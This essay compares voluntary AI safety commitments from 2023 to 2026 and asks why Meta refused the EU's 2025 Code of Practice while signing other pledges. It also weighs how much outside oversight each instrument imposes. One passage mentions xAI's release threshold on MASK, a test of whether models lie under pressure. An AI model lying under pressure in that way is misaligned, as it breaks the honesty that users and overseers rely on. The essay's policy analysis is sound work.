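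Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The UK government's list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

The EU's AI Pact followed in September 2024. Its signers pledged to prepare for the AI Act before its rules applied. The European Commission asked them to take three modest core actions: adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems that might count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were among the first 115 signers, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. Meta was not among them but said it might join later. Mistral was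 also missing from the first list but later signed the Code, so staying out of the Pact did not mean that a company would refuse the Code.

The other two instruments, both from 2026, are the content-labelling code and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The table adds the Code for comparison and lists only signers among the four companies and xAI.

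| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Outside checking | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | Independent experts do part of the testing before release | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | Companies consider external evaluations "as appropriate" | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| EU AI Pact | September 2024 | Voluntary preparation for a binding law | None in the core pledges | Amazon, Google, Microsoft (first list) |
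| The Code | July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | External evaluation before release, with exceptions, and reports to the AI Office | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; xAI for the safety chapter only |
| Content-labelling code | June 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Public authorities enforce the duties behind it | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary, with no penalties | An external auditor or evaluator | Google, Meta, xAI |

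Google is the only company that signed all six. The other three signed four or five each, and Meta's total equals Amazon's.

The accord reverses the pattern of July 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the other executives agreed to it, but neither company signed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted it, according to reports by Semafor and Politico summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). If signing meant accepting outside safety rules and not signing meant rejecting them, Meta would be less willing than Microsoft to accept such rules in 2025 and more willing in 2026.

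A more plausible explanation is that the accord and the Code provide for different kinds of oversight. Under the accord, a company sets up internal controls, assigns a team to check them, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and reports the results to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. Nobody outside the company can demand the auditor's report, whereas a signatory of the Code has to send the AI Office its safety framework, model reports and available external evaluations.

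The board committee is a weaker check at Meta than at most companies because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. It could object to a release, but he could eventually replace its members.

The accord has become a little firmer since September. In early December the signers agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The opinion blog AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* had argued that the accord only committed signers to things they already did. That is roughly right for safety teams and outside evaluations, but less clearly right for a standing audit of whether the controls work. Signing the accord was still a far smaller burden for Meta than signing the Code would have been.

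Microsoft's absence from the accord is poor evidence that it rejects outside checks. Four months earlier, Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Government testing of an unreleased model is arguably a more serious outside check than an audit by someone the company hires. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is known to have explained why it did not sign.

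In August 2026 the White House met Google, Meta and other developers to discuss another American arrangement, a voluntary system for government review of the most advanced models before launch. There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Those details might change the comparison. If Meta has agreed to let officials examine its models before release, it accepts more outside scrutiny than its public signatures suggest.

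Signing a voluntary commitment also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. Google has signed many, but in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

### xAI accepted the safety chapter alone

xAI's partial signature is useful because it separates two things that the Code combined. When the company announced its decision at the end of July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions over-reach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. It then signed the safety chapter and left out the other two.

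xAI has objected to rules about training data elsewhere as well. At the end of 2025 it sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. Its partial signature therefore looks like a considered position on copyright and data, and not just a negotiating tactic in Brussels.

Copyright may explain why Meta refused the whole Code, but it cannot explain why Meta has stayed out of the safety chapter since August 2025. Kaplan announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before xAI signed only the safety chapter, and he may not have known that the Commission would accept this. Meta has known since August 2025. The Commission still accepts new signatories, so Meta could sign that chapter at any time without promising anything on copyright, but it is not known to have done so.

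xAI is a poor model of caution. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and launched Grok 4 that July without publishing a safety report. The framework it published in August 2025 allows a model's release if the model is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A limit that loose would be hard to defend to the AI Office, but the Code's safety chapter lets each company propose its own limits. xAI could therefore sign the chapter sincerely and still take risks that Google or Meta would not.

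### Meta signed the content-labelling code

A year after refusing the Code, Meta signed another code under the same Act. This one covers the labelling of AI content, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*. It explains how developers can mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that computers can recognise them, and how companies that use AI to produce content can visibly label deepfakes and some texts.

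Meta announced its signature in July. Reinisch, its head of public policy for Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that the company had been working on labels for AI content since February 2024 and was developing common technical standards with other companies. He warned that a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. He also promised to work with the AI Office to keep the approach practical.

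Google made almost the same points when it signed. The two companies responded differently to the 2025 Code but similarly to this one.

Meta therefore does not refuse every code that outside experts write for the EU's AI Act. Its objection must concern something in the 2025 Code that the labelling code lacks.

One difference is that Meta can put an invisible mark in a picture without telling a regulator how close its models are to helping someone build a biological weapon. Meta had also largely decided to mark AI-generated content anyway, since the White House commitments of 2023 already included watermarks or similar markers. The law requires marking from August 2026, whether or not a company signs.

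The benefits of signing were similar to those of the 2025 Code. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the code. According to Clubic's *IA générative* (2026), a company outside the code would have to prove its compliance to the authorities of each member state. Avoiding this is a stronger incentive to sign than any the 2025 Code offers, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally whether or not a company signs. The incentive is probably weaker for a chatbot that Meta builds on its own model, since the 2026 amendments gave the Commission powers over such systems too.

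The signature covers less than the headlines implied. On the European Commission's list of 18 November 2026, Meta and Microsoft are among the 103 signatories of the section for developers, but not among the 219 signatories of the section for companies that publish AI content. OpenAI and Anthropic made the same choice, so this seems normal for a model developer. Meta has therefore promised to mark what its systems generate, but has not adopted the code's rules for visibly labelling content that Meta itself publishes.

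### Meta's reports to the UK data regulator

In November 2026 Meta launched its Muse assistant in the United Kingdom. Muse is an AI agent that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Before the launch, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, had spoken to Meta about its responsibilities. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta had also committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme", which would let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

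This scheme is closer to the 2025 Code than the labelling code is, because Meta will report to a regulator repeatedly about a product that is still changing. Meta's agreement shows that it does not object to all such contact. But the regulator published no schedule, list of documents or penalty if Meta stops reporting. The scheme concerns personal data, and the statement does not cover cyberattacks or loss of control.

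The regulator also had some leverage. It can investigate and fine a company under British law regardless of any voluntary scheme, and a dispute at launch could have delayed the product. Something similar happened in 2024, when Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' posts at the regulator's request, made it easier for people to object, and then went ahead. Meta seems willing to cooperate when a regulator's doubts could hold up a particular product. Signing the 2025 Code offered no comparable reward, because Meta could release models in Europe without doing so.

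### Five explanations for Meta's refusal

Kaplan's stated reasons were legal uncertainty, measures that went beyond the Act, and harm to European business. At least five motives could underlie these reasons, and what to expect next from Meta and other companies depends on which of them Meta had.

| Possible motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A principled objection to outside safety rules | Meta also refuses other instruments that involve outside checks on safety |
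| Open-weight release | Meta becomes willing to sign once it keeps its best models closed, and other open-weight developers refuse |
| Copyright exposure | Meta signs the safety chapter alone, and other companies with similar lawsuits refuse the copyright chapter |
| Few business customers | Meta becomes more willing to sign as it sells more AI to companies |
| Wider conflict with Brussels | Meta refuses other EU codes, and so do other companies in disputes with the Commission |

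A principled objection to outside safety rules in general does not explain Meta's decision on the Code, because Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, paid for outside evaluations of Muse Spark, and drafted an accord that calls for external auditors.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Meta may accept outside checks as long as it helps to set the terms and no regulator can enforce them. All the safety instruments it has signed fit that description, unlike the Code's safety chapter. Meta's lobbying is also consistent with this claim. It asked the Commission to remove the Act's whole chapter on general-purpose models, and in 2025 it put tens of millions of dollars into political committees that back state politicians who favour light AI regulation.

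There is some evidence against even the narrow form. When California adopted SB 53, Meta called it a positive step. That law is binding, but unlike the Code's safety chapter, it does not require companies to hire external evaluators or send a regulator a detailed report on every model's risks. Meta may therefore object less to binding safety rules than to rules that let a regulator question its judgement about each model.

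Meta itself gives a slightly different explanation, that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models. The labelling code fits this view fairly well, since it covers what AI systems produce. The accord fits it poorly, because it calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities during training. Perhaps Meta objects less to rules about models when they are short and unenforceable, which would again support the narrow explanation.

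In July 2025, Meta's open-weight releases were a plausible explanation for its refusal to sign the code. The strongest evidence against that explanation is Meta's move to closed models in April 2026, which should have made the safety chapter easier to accept. Meta still did not sign.

Other companies' choices had already weakened it. Mistral, another open-weight developer, had signed the code. OpenAI had also signed, and it released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, four days after the Commission published the first list of signatories.

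Open weights were at most one of several reasons Meta did not sign the Code. Meta later returned to publishing some weights, and may have stayed outside the Code to keep that option simple. But the Act makes Meta responsible for the systemic risks of an open model whether or not it signs, and the safety chapter does not forbid open release.

Meta's move to closed weights doesn't weaken copyright exposure as an explanation for its choice, because the training data raises the same legal questions whether or not people can download the model. A comparison with Anthropic weakens the explanation considerably.

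Anthropic, like Meta, had downloaded books from pirate libraries, and authors had sued it. In mid-July 2025 a US judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action, which exposed Anthropic to potentially enormous damages. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, including its copyright chapter. In September it agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the case. Anthropic had at least as much to fear as Meta, but it evidently did not think that signing would make its position much worse.

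Copyright may still have concerned Meta's lawyers more than Anthropic's. But xAI avoided the copyright chapter by signing only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not do the same.

Meta had less to gain from signing the Code than Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because it has few business customers for AI and gets almost all its revenue from advertising. The other three sell AI through their clouds to banks, hospitals and public bodies. These customers have compliance departments, and a supplier that has signed the Code can easily answer some of their questions. The list of signatories supports this explanation, because several of the smaller names on it, such as Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER, sell mainly to businesses, as does IBM.

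This explanation still holds after Meta's move to closed models, and it can now be tested. In September 2026 Zuckerberg presented Meta Enterprise Platform, which sells AI agents, coding tools and access to Muse models, as "the next major pillar of our business", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. If companies sign because their customers expect it, Meta should soon come under pressure to sign, or at least to explain to European customers how it complies without signing. A few months is too little time to judge whether this is happening.

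Amazon fits this explanation poorly. It has not signed the labelling code, even though it has a very large business selling AI to companies, many of which will have to mark AI-generated content.

Meta's refusal to sign the code could have been part of its wider conflict with the Commission in 2025. That April, the Commission fined the company 200 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

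Later events do not support this. Meta signed the labelling code in 2026 while still in conflict with the Commission. Google signed it about a week after receiving a record EU fine, according to Clubic. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, as Help Net Security reported. xAI was still listed for the safety chapter in September. Companies evidently sign the Commission's codes while fighting it on other matters. Meta's conflict with the Commission may explain Kaplan's combative tone better than it explains the company's decision.

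Meta's conduct fits a combination of two reasons. It disliked giving a regulator detailed insight into its safety decisions, and because it lacked the cloud companies' business customers, it had little to gain commercially from doing so. Neither reason implies that Meta was indifferent to safety, and its public reports on Muse Spark were more detailed than anything the Code requires companies to publish.

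### Acceptance or the cheapest route?

The signers deserve the same scepticism. A company that accepts outside rules and one that only wants the easiest way to comply will both sign when signing saves work. Their behaviour should differ when a commitment becomes burdensome or when the unwelcome parts are easy to leave out.

Google's case is the strongest of the three because the safety chapter applied to Gemini at once, so signing brought an immediate burden. Suppose this burden reduced the share of purely cost-minded companies that would sign from 75% to 50%. The estimate from the earlier example would then rise from 55% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, which is some evidence of acceptance but far from proof.

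Walker's reservations fit both readings. A company that accepts outside rules in principle can still want better ones, and a cost-minded company has good reason to complain even as it signs. His warnings about copyright and trade secrets would mean more if Google had acted on them. Google could have left out the copyright chapter, as xAI did, but it signed all three chapters.

In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop its fact-checking commitments under the EU's voluntary disinformation code, shortly before that code gained a formal role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Because Google has been willing to withdraw from commitments when the legal stakes increase, its decision to keep the 2025 AI Code intact, even after enforcement began in August 2026, is slight evidence that it accepts the Code's rules. It may instead have found proving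 compliance by its own methods more burdensome than the commitments it disliked.

Microsoft signed the code despite having argued at length against compulsory external evaluation. This could mean that it respected the outcome or that it saw no better option. Its agreement to government testing in the United States makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, because no law forced Microsoft to accept it. But Microsoft also has commercial reasons to look controllable, and outside checks help it sell products like the new Copilot. When Nadella described that product in the autumn of 2026, he emphasised that a customer's own policies must be able to govern what AI agents do, Asianet Newsable reported.

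A commitment made for commercial reasons can still have value. If banks and governments keep asking for proof of compliance, Microsoft may keep to the Code longer than a company with sincere but changeable convictions would. But its support then depends on its customers, who may care much more about data protection and reliability than about catastrophic risks.

Amazon's view of outside safety rules is the hardest to infer from its choices. It signed the Code but was on neither list for the labelling code in November 2026, and it did not sign the accord. EuroCommerce, a retail association that includes Amazon, H&M and Ikea, asked the EU to exempt AI-generated advertising from the transparency rules, according to Sostav's *Google поддержала кодекс о маркировке ИИ-контента*. An exemption would suit Amazon, which sells advertising and hosts many sellers who could use AI to make product images.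 But EuroCommerce has many members, so its request may not reflect Amazon's view on labelling.

If Amazon were committed to outside rules, it would probably have signed at least one of the two texts from 2026, since both ask for less than the safety chapter does. It might well have skipped them if it chooses commitments by how burdensome they are and thought its existing procedures were good enough. The second explanation fits its choices a little better, but Amazon has not publicly explained any of them, and they could also reflect separate decisions by separate legal teams.
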